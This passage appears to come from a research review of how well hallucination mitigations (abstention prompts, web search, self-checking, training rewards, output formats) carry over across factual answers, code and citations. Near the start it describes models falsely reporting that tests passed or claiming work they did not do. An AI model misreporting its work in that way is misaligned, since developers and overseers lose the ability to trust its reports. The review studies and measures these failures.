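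Developers can also check these claims with ordinary software. If a model writes that all the tests passed, a program can look for the test command in the log and compare the command's output with the claim. The comparison is necessary because a model might run 40 tests, three of which fail, and still report success. Like looking up a package in a registry, this check is narrow, and it cannot establish that the tests were the right ones to run.

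Anthropic distinguishes factual hallucination from what it calls input hallucination, which includes making up the contents of a file or pretending to have a tool. Input hallucination partly overlaps with false claims of completed actions. A model that invents a file's contents is in effect claiming to have read the file, but a model that misreports a test result may have used a real tool.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of hallucination have fallen together. Anthropic reported gains on both for Claude Opus 4.7. *Honesty & Hallucinations* is an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and safety tests. It describes separate tests for each kind of hallucination and reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

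This pattern is weak evidence of transfer. According to the same summary, honesty and fewer hallucinations were both core aims of the model's training, so Anthropic may have reduced each kind of hallucination directly. To show transfer, a developer would need to train a model to abstain only on factual questions, then measure whether it also stopped claiming work it had not done. The figures also come from Anthropic itself, and one kind of hallucination could have improved less than the others even if "nearly every measure" improved.

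The trend on factual claims has since reversed slightly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 hallucinates factual claims a little more than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. A model that declines to answer less often can give more correct answers and also more wrong ones, as the comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA showed. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

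The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 concerns factual claims, so it does not show whether false reports of completed work also rose. A newer model might guess dates more readily but report failed tests more carefully, or it might be overconfident about both. A developer who relies on a model to run tests therefore cannot rely on its factual hallucination rate instead of checking the log.

A low rate of false reports in a developer's own tests would not show that the rate is low for other users either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended. A week after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

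## The same mitigation tested on several output types

No published experiment appears to give models the same instruction and then count hallucinations in factual answers, code and citations. Several studies come close by testing one mitigation across different formats, tasks or subjects.

### One instruction in prose and in forms

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed form. A developer might ask for JSON, a text format with labelled fields, so that a program can copy the "sentiment" field into a dashboard. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models put in such fields when they have no evidence.

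In one task, models saw social media posts with counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in 40 of 40 when it had to fill in a form with a required sentiment field.

Usman then added a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to state when it had no data on reactions. In prose, this cut the invention rate from 39 to 4 percent. In the required form on the same subject, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. It worked completely for phi-4, which went from inventing every time to leaving the fields empty. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to invent anything with or without the instruction.

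The comparison is limited because the prose figures come from an earlier version of the task and the test with the form had only ten trials per model. A model that invented something in all ten trials could still have a true invention rate as low as about 70 percent, so Usman could have missed a modest effect.

Usman also tested a form that let the model enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty. GPT-5.5 used this option every time. The nine open-weight models still invented reactions in 60 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent without the option.

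The rate of invention also varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the mood of a crowd in 90 percent of trials with the required form, but never invented the feelings of a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed. The two forms were not quite equivalent, because the customer form required a word-for-word quotation, which makes the invention more obvious.

### Permission to abstain from citing

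There is some evidence that permission to abstain reduces invented citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested it on academic, medical and legal questions and found fewer invented citations on every type of question, including unanswerable ones, where the right response is to decline.

Permission to abstain and a prompt labelled "citations expected" were both associated with fewer inventions. The study's regression estimates each prompt's effect relative to a baseline prompt, and the coefficients are −2.72 for permission to abstain and −3.20 for "citations expected".

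The experiment varies the subject but not the output type, and even the subjects are hard to compare. The researchers could not verify 9.4 percent of the legal citations, compared with at most 0.15 percent in the other two subjects, because the legal database they used has more gaps.

### Web search in cited prose and in code

HalluHard allows a more direct comparison between prose and code. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions, with 250 each on research, legal cases and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming in Python, R, Scala and Elixir. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each prose subject and all 200 in programming.

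For the prose answers, the judging software works in four steps.

1. A model extracts the claims that come with a citation, and the software picks five from each answer.
2. For each claim, the software searches the web up to five times and downloads the full text of promising sources, including PDFs.
3. It selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant passages.
4. A model decides whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

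For code, GPT-5-mini reads the whole answer and can search the web. It marks the answer as hallucinated if it finds even one invented installation command, import or function call.

The standard for prose is strict. The judge rejected one reference that gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, although a human annotator had accepted it. On research claims that two annotators also checked, the judge agreed with them on 97 percent of reference decisions and 88 percent of content decisions. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, agreement was 94 and 86 percent. These human checks did not cover code.

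The table shows hallucination rates without and with web search for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Relative reduction | GPT-5.2-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (per claim) | 44.8% → 33.0% | 26% | 33.5% → 35.6% | −6% |
| Research (per claim) | 84.0% → 29.6% | 65% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 30% |
| Medicine (per claim) | 85.6% → 29.2% | 66% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 34% |
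| Code (per response) | 25.7% → 29.0% | −13% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 51% |

Search worked least well on code for Opus and on law for GPT, where the hallucination rate rose slightly. Both increases could easily be due to chance. Even if every response and claim is treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8 for Opus on code, and from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 6 for GPT on law.

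Web search helped GPT most with code, while the Opus results alone might suggest that it helps with cited prose but not with code. The benefit for GPT's code is probably larger than it appears, because a per-response rate tends to understate how much a mitigation reduces invention per function call.

The effect of search varied almost as much between subjects within the same output type as it did between output types. Law, research and medicine all call for prose with citations, and the judge scores them in much the same way, but the relative reduction in hallucinations for Opus was more than twice as large in research and medicine as in law.

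Fan and colleagues do not explain why search did not help Opus with code. They used each company's default search settings, so Opus may have searched less often when programming. Most of the increase in Opus's rate came from Elixir, the least familiar of the four languages to many programmers, where it rose from 23 to 32 percent. It changed by less than 3 points in the other three languages. GPT's rate fell in all four.

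### What search fixes in a citation

Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content-grounding failures separately for the research questions. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent of claims, and its content-grounding failures fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, and its content-grounding failures fell from 73.8 to 51.6 percent.

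Reference failures and content-grounding failures overlap heavily, because the judge is instructed to fail a claim on content whenever its reference fails. Some of the fall in content-grounding failures may therefore come from search replacing fake papers with real ones that support the claims. Subtracting reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims whose cited source is real but does not support them.

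| Per 100 research claims | Opus, no search | Opus, search | GPT, no search | GPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or details wrong | 39 | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Real source that does not fully support the claim | 45 | 23 | 47 | 46 |
| Supported claim | 16 | 70 | 25 | 47 |

For GPT, search removed most of the fake or faulty references but left the number of unsupported claims with real references almost unchanged. Some claims may have remained unsupported even after search corrected their references. A user who checked only whether the cited papers existed would see a large improvement but miss that nearly half the claims still lacked proper support.

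Opus halved the number of claims in this category. Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources explains the difference. Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers. Many of these papers were PDFs that the models could not open from a link, so GPT may have described papers after reading only a title or an abstract.

An encyclopaedia page may also be easier for the judge to check than a long paper, because the judge receives only about 1,500 words of evidence. This could explain some of Opus's advantage. An encyclopaedia page may be less useful to a researcher than an original paper, but the hallucination rate does not measure usefulness.

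### Reasoning and later turns

Some models can reason at length before they answer. The table shows hallucination rates without and with this reasoning, and without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% → 46.9% | 91.1% → 87.3% | 92.8% → 83.8% | 50.3% → 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% → 33.5% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 36.8% → 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% → 55.7% | 90.1% → 88.6% | 89.0% → 88.1% | 67.8% → 74.6% |

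Reasoning reduced hallucinations in law and code for both GPT models, but had little effect on research questions for either of them or for DeepSeek. It made no real difference to DeepSeek's prose, and raised its hallucination rate in code by 7 percentage points.

Even within code, reasoning did not help in every language. With reasoning, GPT-5's hallucination rate fell from 63 to 41 percent in Scala but rose from 29 to 35 percent in Python. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek also did worse in Python with reasoning. Python had the lowest rates for most models. Reasoning may lead a model to write longer or more ambitious programs, which have more chances for error.

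More reasoning did not always reduce the hallucination rate further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46 percent with no reasoning, 29 percent at low effort, 34 percent at medium and 26 percent at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45 percent at every level. But with more reasoning its answers contained more references and more claims that the judge could check, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 550 at low effort to about 650 at high effort.

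As conversations went on, models tended to hallucinate more in answers about law, research and medicine, but less in code. Fan and colleagues attribute the increase to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since the whole conversation is in the prompt. On research questions, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later in the conversation, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

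In programming conversations, hallucination rates fell over time. The researchers found that these conversations often began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to one function or bug, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up. Testing a mitigation only on first answers could therefore understate the problem in cited prose and overstate it in code.

### Short answers about real and fictional works

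High hallucination rates in long answers could mean that models rarely abstain, or that the questions are too difficult. To explore this, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. The art and research questions came in two versions with the same wording, one about real but obscure works, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the other about works that do not exist.

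A typical question about a fictional work was who wrote the paper "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". A question about a real work was which permanent identifier belonged to a paper with six citations on COVID-19 plasma donors.

Models abstained more on the fictional works and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about an obscure real work for a model to guess, but no consistent trace of a fictional title. Tests on fictional places such as "Zynthoria" may therefore overstate how well a mitigation works on real papers or packages that appear only rarely in the training data.

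The models also abstained much more in these short answers than in the long ones. This is consistent with abstention failing to transfer from short answers to cited prose, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the long questions covered different material and the instruction to cite sources for factual claims did not explicitly allow the model to say it had none.

The scoring also complicates the comparison. When the judge extracts claims from long answers, it skips expressions of uncertainty. If an answer contained four sound claims and an expression of uncertainty in place of a fifth, only the four claims would count toward the hallucination rate. The expression of uncertainty would improve the rate only if it replaced a false claim.

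GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure real works, while DeepSeek showed the opposite trend. Otherwise, the researchers found no clear link between abstention and subject. This suggests that the differences between law, research and medicine in the long answers come partly from the questions and available sources, rather than from models generally guessing more in some fields.

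### One revision procedure on five tasks

Unlike web search, self-checking relies on information the model already has. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, tested a four-step self-checking procedure on question answering, dialogue, summaries, maths word problems and pairs of contradictory texts.

1. The model plans how to check the text.
2. It carries out the plan and writes down its reasoning.
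3. It answers yes or no to whether the text contains a hallucination.
4. If the answer is yes, it uses the reasoning to write a revised version.

The prompts differ between tasks mainly in a short task description. For summaries, for example, the model is given a document and a summary and has to determine whether the summary contains hallucinated content. For maths, it has to determine whether the problem is unanswerable, such as when a necessary number is missing.

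The table compares HalluClean with a simple request to find and fix hallucinations, using GPT-3.5-turbo for both. The figure for the simple request comes first, followed by the figure for HalluClean.

| Task | Hallucinations removed | Acceptable revisions | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 20.5% → 72.5% | 12.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 38% |
| Dialogue | 57.5% → 89.0% | 53.0% → 83.0% | 25% → 50% |
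| Summaries | 14.5% → 59.5% | 7.0% → 59.0% | 3% → 21% |
| Maths problems | 42.0% → 75.5% | 13.0% → 45.0% | 23% → 12% |
| Contradictions | 30.7% → 87.3% | 30.7% → 79.3% | 3% → 13% |

Zhao and Zhang do not report the last column, which is calculated from their accuracy and F1 scores on the assumption that half the test items contained a hallucination. The same calculation gives the share of hallucinated items that each method flagged. This share closely matches the share "removed" in all five tasks, so almost every hallucinated item that the model flagged counted as repaired.

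In question answering, HalluClean removed 72.5 percent of hallucinations, according to GPT-4o-mini's check of the revised text, but produced an acceptable answer in only 25.5 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge, which may explain the gap. When asked directly, it caught only about 40 percent of the hallucinated answers, so it could easily have passed a revision that replaced one wrong answer with another.

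The standard for an acceptable revision also varied between tasks. For maths problems, the model had to identify why the problem was unanswerable. In the other tasks, the revision had to be similar enough to a reference text. A long summary with one wrong name might pass this test, while a short answer with the wrong name might not, so the results do not show that HalluClean repairs summaries more reliably than answers.

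HalluClean's false alarms matter because the system revises whatever it flags. In dialogue, it would rewrite about half the correct responses. GPT-4o had a similar problem with technical explanations in ReFACT, where it rejected about a third of the correct answers.

The targeting score here, like the one used for factual questions and packages, is the share of hallucinated items flagged minus the share of sound items flagged. HalluClean raised this score in every task, from 0.19 to 0.33 in question answering, 0.32 to 0.39 in dialogue, 0.12 to 0.38 in summaries, 0.19 to 0.63 in maths and 0.28 to 0.74 for contradictions. The size of the improvement varied widely, from 0.07 in dialogue to 0.46 for contradictions.

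Zhao and Zhang also tested the task description without the planning and reasoning steps. For contradictions, the description raised the F1 score from 46 to 83 percent, and adding the other steps raised it only to 87. In maths, the description made no difference, while the other steps raised the score from 50 to 80 percent. A version without task-specific wording might therefore transfer well to maths problems but poorly to contradictions. None of the five tasks involves code or citations, where a model would have to check names that may not appear in the text.

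### Training a model to know its limits

A mitigation that changes the model might carry over more widely than one that changes its prompt. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes an early test. The researchers used trivia questions to train models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it. They then tested these predictions on other tasks, including code.

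The predictions partly carried over, but the stated probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of tasks. A developer could use such a predictor to decide when a model should abstain, though a confidence threshold chosen on trivia might be too high or too low for code. Predicting whether a program will work also differs from predicting whether it contains an invented name, because programs can fail for many other reasons.

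R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model to express uncertainty in its answers. The researchers first have the model answer questions with known answers, then train it to add that it is sure when its answer was right and unsure when it was wrong. They reported that this ability carried over to question sets the model had not trained on. Like Kadavath and colleagues, they were testing whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. A model needs more than that ability to write a program or a reference list without inventing anything.

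### Training a model to use what it knows

Other methods train the model to be right more often instead of abstaining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Memory Alignment* that when a model gave a wrong answer, it often gave the right one if asked several more times with more random sampling. Their method trains the model to prefer its own right answers.

They took questions from a Chinese online encyclopaedia, such as what year the first microwave quantum amplifier was made (1954). The model answered each question eight times, and a second model marked the answers against the encyclopaedia. They then paired right and wrong answers to the same question, with up to eight pairs per question, and trained the model to make the right answer in each pair more likely relative to the wrong one.

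The published version, *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, calls the method PKUE. The table uses figures from the paper's first version and shows accuracy before and after training for the runs that used 24,000 questions.

| Test | What the model produces | Qwen2-7B | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench | Short answers, as in training | 56.3% → 58.8% | 48.2% → 57.4% |
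| HalluQA | Answers to misleading questions | 46.4% → 49.8% | 32.0% → 38.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Answers to misleading questions | 52.8% → 54.5% | 30.2% → 33.8% |
| CMMLU | Multiple-choice answers | 80.9% → 82.2% | 48.9% → 50.1% |
| HaluEval | Judgments of whether a text contains a hallucination | 52.3% → 54.0% | 50.4% → 50.6% |

Baichuan1 gained 9.1 percentage points on new questions like those in training, but only 1.3 points on multiple choice and 0.3 on judging texts. Qwen2 gained only 2.5 points on those questions, but its gains on the other tests were between 1.3 and 3.3 points. A small average improvement that transfers evenly may be less useful than a large one that transfers badly, so a study should report the absolute gain as well as the share that carries over.

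Both models also improved on a broader test that includes maths, writing and logical reasoning. None of the tests measured invented packages or references. A model that makes better use of its memory might recall more package names correctly, but the results do not establish this. They also provide little evidence about abstention, because FactualBench counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

The researchers compared their method with three others that train models on open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography. This gives some evidence about transfer in the opposite direction, from long answers to short ones. For Qwen2, none of the three improved accuracy on FactualBench, and one lowered it by 3 points. For Baichuan1, the three raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points, while the researchers' method raised it by 9.1.

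Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that scores for open-ended answers mix accuracy with length, which gives the model a confusing signal. They may be right, but their method used FactualBench questions in training and the other methods did not, so the FactualBench test favoured it. Their method also had the best average on the other benchmarks, which are a fairer comparison.

### Rewarding abstention

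Recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each response's reward with the group's average.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If every response in the group is wrong or an abstention, all of them score 0 and the training does not favor abstaining. If at least one response is right, "I don't know" scores below the group's average. The training therefore never makes abstention more likely and often makes it less likely.

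*KARL* (2026) found this effect in practice. Training with this reward on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, improved accuracy both there and on question sets outside the training data. But the models stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated at a high rate, giving more wrong answers when they lacked the knowledge. Reporting only accuracy on new tasks could make this look like successful mitigation.

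Scoring an error −1 and an abstention 0 gives a model a reason to abstain. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent, the same as when a prompt states these payoffs.

The acceptable risk of error depends on the use, which is a problem for transfer even if the model learns the rule perfectly. A 60 percent chance of being right might justify guessing in a quiz, but most developers would not want to install a package that has a 40 percent chance of being invented. A prompt can set a different confidence threshold for each use, whereas a fixed training reward applies the same one to everything.

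*TIAR* bases the reward for abstaining on the difficulty of the question, from +1 when every attempt to answer fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a related method for models that search the web. It measures how often a model without the option to abstain gets each training question right, then uses that rate to set the reward for abstaining. Setting a minimum for the estimated chance of success, such as 5 percent, stops the model from giving up too early on hard questions.

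These methods adjust to the difficulty of the question, not to the harm an error would do. They also need many questions with answers that software can check. A developer could reward correct package names in a similar way by checking them against a registry. But a request for five relevant papers has no single right answer, and a reward based only on whether the papers exist would favour famous ones.

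*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards of different sizes for abstaining across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. A reward chosen for a large model may therefore make a smaller one abstain too much, even on the same kind of question.

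Training can also teach a model to abstain when a question lacks a necessary fact. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, trained a model with 3 billion parameters partly on maths problems that researchers had altered to make them unanswerable. That skill might help with an impossible programming request, but it is less likely to help when the request is sound and the model can't recall the package name.

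## Explanations from output format and training examples

A model that declines a trivia question may still invent a package name or a reference. The output format, the training examples and the prompt may each help explain this, whatever happens inside the model. The format may leave no place to mark an item as unknown, or the text so far may already require one. The training examples may have shown "I don't know" as the response to missing knowledge only in question answering. The prompt may also ask for complete work, which conflicts with permission to decline.

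### One gap in three requests

Suppose a model can describe the paper "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks" but can't produce its correct publication year, 2012. A user might ask for the year, a Python script that puts the paper on a timeline, or a BibTeX entry.

| Request | Where the year goes | How the model could abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The whole answer | Reply "I don't know" |
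| Script | One argument, as in `add_paper(title, year=2012)` | Write `year=None`, raise an error or mark the gap in a comment |
| BibTeX entry | One field, `year = {2012}` | Leave the field out or label it "unverified" |

Declining to write the whole script or BibTeX entry would withhold parts that the model could get right, as it would with a technical explanation. The model instead has to abstain on one part and complete the rest, and the usual instruction to say "I don't know" doesn't specify how to do this.

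According to the format explanation, models invent a year because a script or BibTeX entry needs one, but a year is rarely strictly required. Python accepts `year=None`, although the script may crash later when it sorts the papers, and the standard BibTeX styles only give a warning when the year is missing. It is more plausible that models invent a year because these outputs normally include one and the request doesn't suggest an alternative. If so, models should invent less when the prompt gives an acceptable way to mark a missing value, and most where there is no room for a caveat.

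### Room for a gap and permission to leave one

Usman found a similar pattern within a single form. GPT-5.5 had to fill in the form for a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed, giving a sentiment chosen from a fixed list, a list of complaints and a quotation. In 20 trials, it invented the sentiment every time and the complaints three times, but never the quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model wrote "no quote available". An invented quotation is also more blatant than an invented sentiment, so the sentiment field's lack of room for a caveat may not be the only cause of the difference.

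Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but this fits GPT-5.5 much better than the other models. In prose, the models could easily have written that they had no data, but nine of the 13 still invented a reaction to a social media post in at least 82 percent of their answers, so the form could not raise their rate much.

Letting weaker models leave a field unanswered was also not enough to make them do so reliably. Usman ran five open models with software that restricted their output to text that fit the form, and every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In about 200 trials, the models never used these options in the three fields that described the reaction, and used them 12 times in a field for how controversial the post was.

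*Depth and Autonomy* (2025) tests separately whether the output format leaves room for a missing answer and whether the prompt permits one. The researchers gave GPT-5 a seventh-century letter on government and asked for evidence that it advocates a two-chamber legislature, which it does not. They varied the number of items requested and whether the prompt added, "Or, you can say: 'There is no evidence for that!'" The table shows the average number of items over 50 runs.

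| Items requested | Without the added sentence | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.3 | 0 |

Allowing zero items reduced the average by only 29 percent, while the added sentence almost eliminated the inventions, even when the requested range excluded zero. The literal format explanation predicts instead that making zero a valid number would account for most of the reduction.

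No item could be right in this task, so it cannot reveal over-abstention. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the answer options for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions raised abstention by 34.5%, while changing the question format had an effect about a tenth as large. This is a reason to check for over-abstention, since some of an escape hatch's apparent benefit may come from models choosing an option simply because it is there.

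Function calls, in which a model asks software to run a named function with particular values, look like a harder case because a call must include every required value. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), using values the model had not yet obtained accounted for over 66 percent of failures in every model, while most models rarely called nonexistent functions. This pattern fits the format explanation, but the prompt listed the available functions, so the model did not have to recall their names. The researchers attribute the failures to models losing track of which values they had.

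Models can also reply in ordinary text instead of making the call. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested whether they do this when the user leaves out a necessary value or the list of tools lacks a necessary function. GPT-5.4 correctly chose whether to act or hold back about 82 percent of the time for missing values and 80 percent for missing functions. The weakest of the seven models scored 70 and 66 percent. A strict format therefore does not force a model to make things up, at least when it can look for the missing information in the conversation.

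### When earlier text promises an item

Under the commitment explanation, a model that has already written `year =` or "The third study is" is more likely to continue with a plausible value than to stop, even if the format allows it to stop.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied an early version of this idea in *From Loops to Oops*. They describe hallucination as a fallback for when a model lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. One of their prompts began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and ended with the number 1, although the rings have only five colours. They gave older open models 95 such prompts. The models typically listed correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves.

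That order is weak evidence for commitment, because after five correct colours every new item has to be wrong. Removing the number 25 was a better test, because the prompt then no longer specified more items than exist. Larger Pythia models still invented about six items per list. They can therefore invent items without an explicit count, though the opening of a list may itself suggest that more items will follow.

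Ivgi and colleagues also told instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, to list only "facts you are sure of" and stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of them invented more. Naser's instruction to cite only papers the model is confident exist is very similar, so this result is a reason to doubt that it helped. Examples worked better for some models without instruction tuning. After seeing three short lists that each ended with a change of topic, the Llama 3 models often changed topic too instead of inventing items. Because the instruction and the examples were tested on different models, the comparison between them is only suggestive. The researchers left code to future work.

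Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested what models do after committing to a wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, 500 on each topic. Both models gave the yes or no as their first word over 95 percent of the time, then justified it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

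Across the three subjects, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own false justifications in a separate session, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. A model that can identify a claim as false may therefore still write it to support an earlier answer. The evidence from prime numbers is weaker because the correct answer to every question was "yes" and every proposed factor was false. A bias towards "no" would produce both the original mistake and the later rejection of the false factor. The other two subjects don't have this problem, since the original mistake there was to say "yes".

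Asking the models to reason before answering reduced their average error rates from 60 percent for ChatGPT and 83 percent for GPT-4 to no more than about 30 percent on any subject. The commitment explanation predicts this drop, but reasoning also gives a model more steps to work out the answer, and the researchers had chosen two of the three subjects because a model cannot solve them in one step. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained claims it could recognise as false about 95 percent of the time.

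A later study, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), found commitment in short factual answers too. Models sometimes gave a wrong answer despite assigning at least 20 percent probability to the right one. In instruction-tuned models with 70 billion or more parameters, almost no uncertainty about the rest of the answer remained by the second token. In longer text, according to the study, a model commits at several points. In a BibTeX entry, for example, it might commit to a paper when it writes the title and to a journal later on.

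If models invent details partly because the text they have already written commits them to providing some, the option to express uncertainty should work better before that commitment than after it. A prompt could ask the model to list the details it is unsure of before it writes the entry, or a form could begin with a field for whether evidence exists. Nobody seems to have tested whether this order reduces invented references or packages.

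### Responses to unfamiliar training examples

Format and commitment do not explain why models differ so much on the same form. On the required form about social media posts, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in all 40 trials, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually invented a reaction. Usman attributes the difference to training, but Anthropic has not published enough about that training to check this explanation.

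Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest how training could have this effect. During fine-tuning, a model learns from example requests and responses, some of which concern things it did not learn in pretraining. It cannot work out the right responses to these unfamiliar examples from what it knows, but it can still reduce its training error with a blind guess, which is the mix of responses that best fits those examples overall. Kang and colleagues argue that the model falls back on this guess whenever it is later given an unfamiliar request.

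To test this, they had Llama 2 7B answer each question in a trivia set 12 times and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model.

1. The first learned from the right answer to every question.
2. The second learned to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and to give the right answer to the rest.
3. The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but on questions chosen at random.

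On new questions, the first version gave more wrong answers as familiarity decreased, while the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The phrase was therefore useful only when training had paired it with questions the model couldn't answer.

The same happened with arbitrary responses. When the unfamiliar examples in a multiple-choice set had only B or C as answers, the model moved towards an even split between B and C on new unfamiliar questions.

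Rewards also changed the model's fallback. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when abstaining lost no points.

Kang and colleagues did not test whether a fallback learned on questions carries over to code or citations. Their theory describes a single guess that does not depend on the request, so taken literally it predicts that a model would also reply "I don't know" when asked for unfamiliar code. But a model trained on many kinds of request can reduce its training error further by guessing differently for each kind. If its coding examples always contain complete programs, its best guess for unfamiliar code is a complete program with plausible names. This would explain poor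 transfer, but the experiment did not establish it.

Their work on longer text supports the same conclusion. For biographies and plot summaries, they trained a reward model, which scores responses during fine-tuning, to give low scores to unfamiliar content. They could not replace unfamiliar responses with "I don't know", because a good response leaves out only the doubtful details. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, using the reward model raised the share of true facts from 47 to 64 percent in biographies and from 45 to 80 percent in plot summaries. The models also gave at least as many true facts as before, so the improvement did not depend on withholding correct information. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each task.

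Other studies give mixed support. R-Tuning, which trains models to say whether they are sure of their answers, carried over to new question sets. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time and found only partial transfer. Fine-tuning on the easier questions improved correct abstention on other question sets for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the harder questions helped only the larger model, and reinforcement learning made models overconfident. These studies trained and tested models only on answering questions, where the training-example explanation predicts the best transfer.

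A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, with "I don't know" as the response to the unfamiliar ones. One copy would also train on complete programs, and the other on programs with a marked gap wherever the original model did not know the package. If the explanation is right, the second copy should invent far fewer packages. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

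### Demands for complete work

A model that has learned to leave gaps may still fill them when the user asks for complete work. *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research* (2025) reports that Perplexity, an AI tool used in the study to rebuild healthcare simulations, replaced parts of its Python code with comments such as "remaining functions go here". Adding "Show all of the model code" to the prompt was one way to stop this. Perplexity was probably shortening its answer rather than marking code it couldn't write, but the same request might lead a model to fill gaps it should leave.

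*Paper Pilot* (2026) compared two system prompts on a task that required citations, only one of which gave the model an alternative to citing. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini four real papers and asked for a review of six subtopics, each with at least one citation. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics. One prompt let the model cite any literature it knew. The other limited it to the supplied papers, banned fabrication and told it to write a placeholder beginning "TBD" for any subtopic without support.

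With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 gave 135 citations, of which 34 (25 percent) were fabricated, 41 were to real papers outside the supplied set, and 60 were to supplied papers. With the second prompt, it gave 60 citations, all to supplied papers, and used the placeholder for all 30 unsupported subtopics. The second prompt therefore removed all the fabricated citations and 41 percent of the real ones, for a score of 0.59 on the targeting measure used for packages.

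The placeholder may have contributed little to this, because a model that cited only the four permitted papers could not fabricate a citation, with or without a placeholder. The placeholder may, however, help a model mark gaps instead of filling them with uncited prose. GPT-4o-mini fabricated no citations under either prompt, but it wrote uncited prose on all 60 unsupported subtopics under the first prompt and marked 58 of them as gaps under the second.

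The researchers also tried the two kinds of prompt on numbers, asking for results that were missing from small made-up datasets. The share of missing numbers that the models invented fell from 73 percent to zero for GPT-5.2 and from 100 to 27 percent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini marked 97 percent of the gaps in citations but only 73 percent of the gaps in numbers, so a similar option to mark gaps was less reliable for numbers. The tasks also differed, and the researchers call the results on numbers preliminary.

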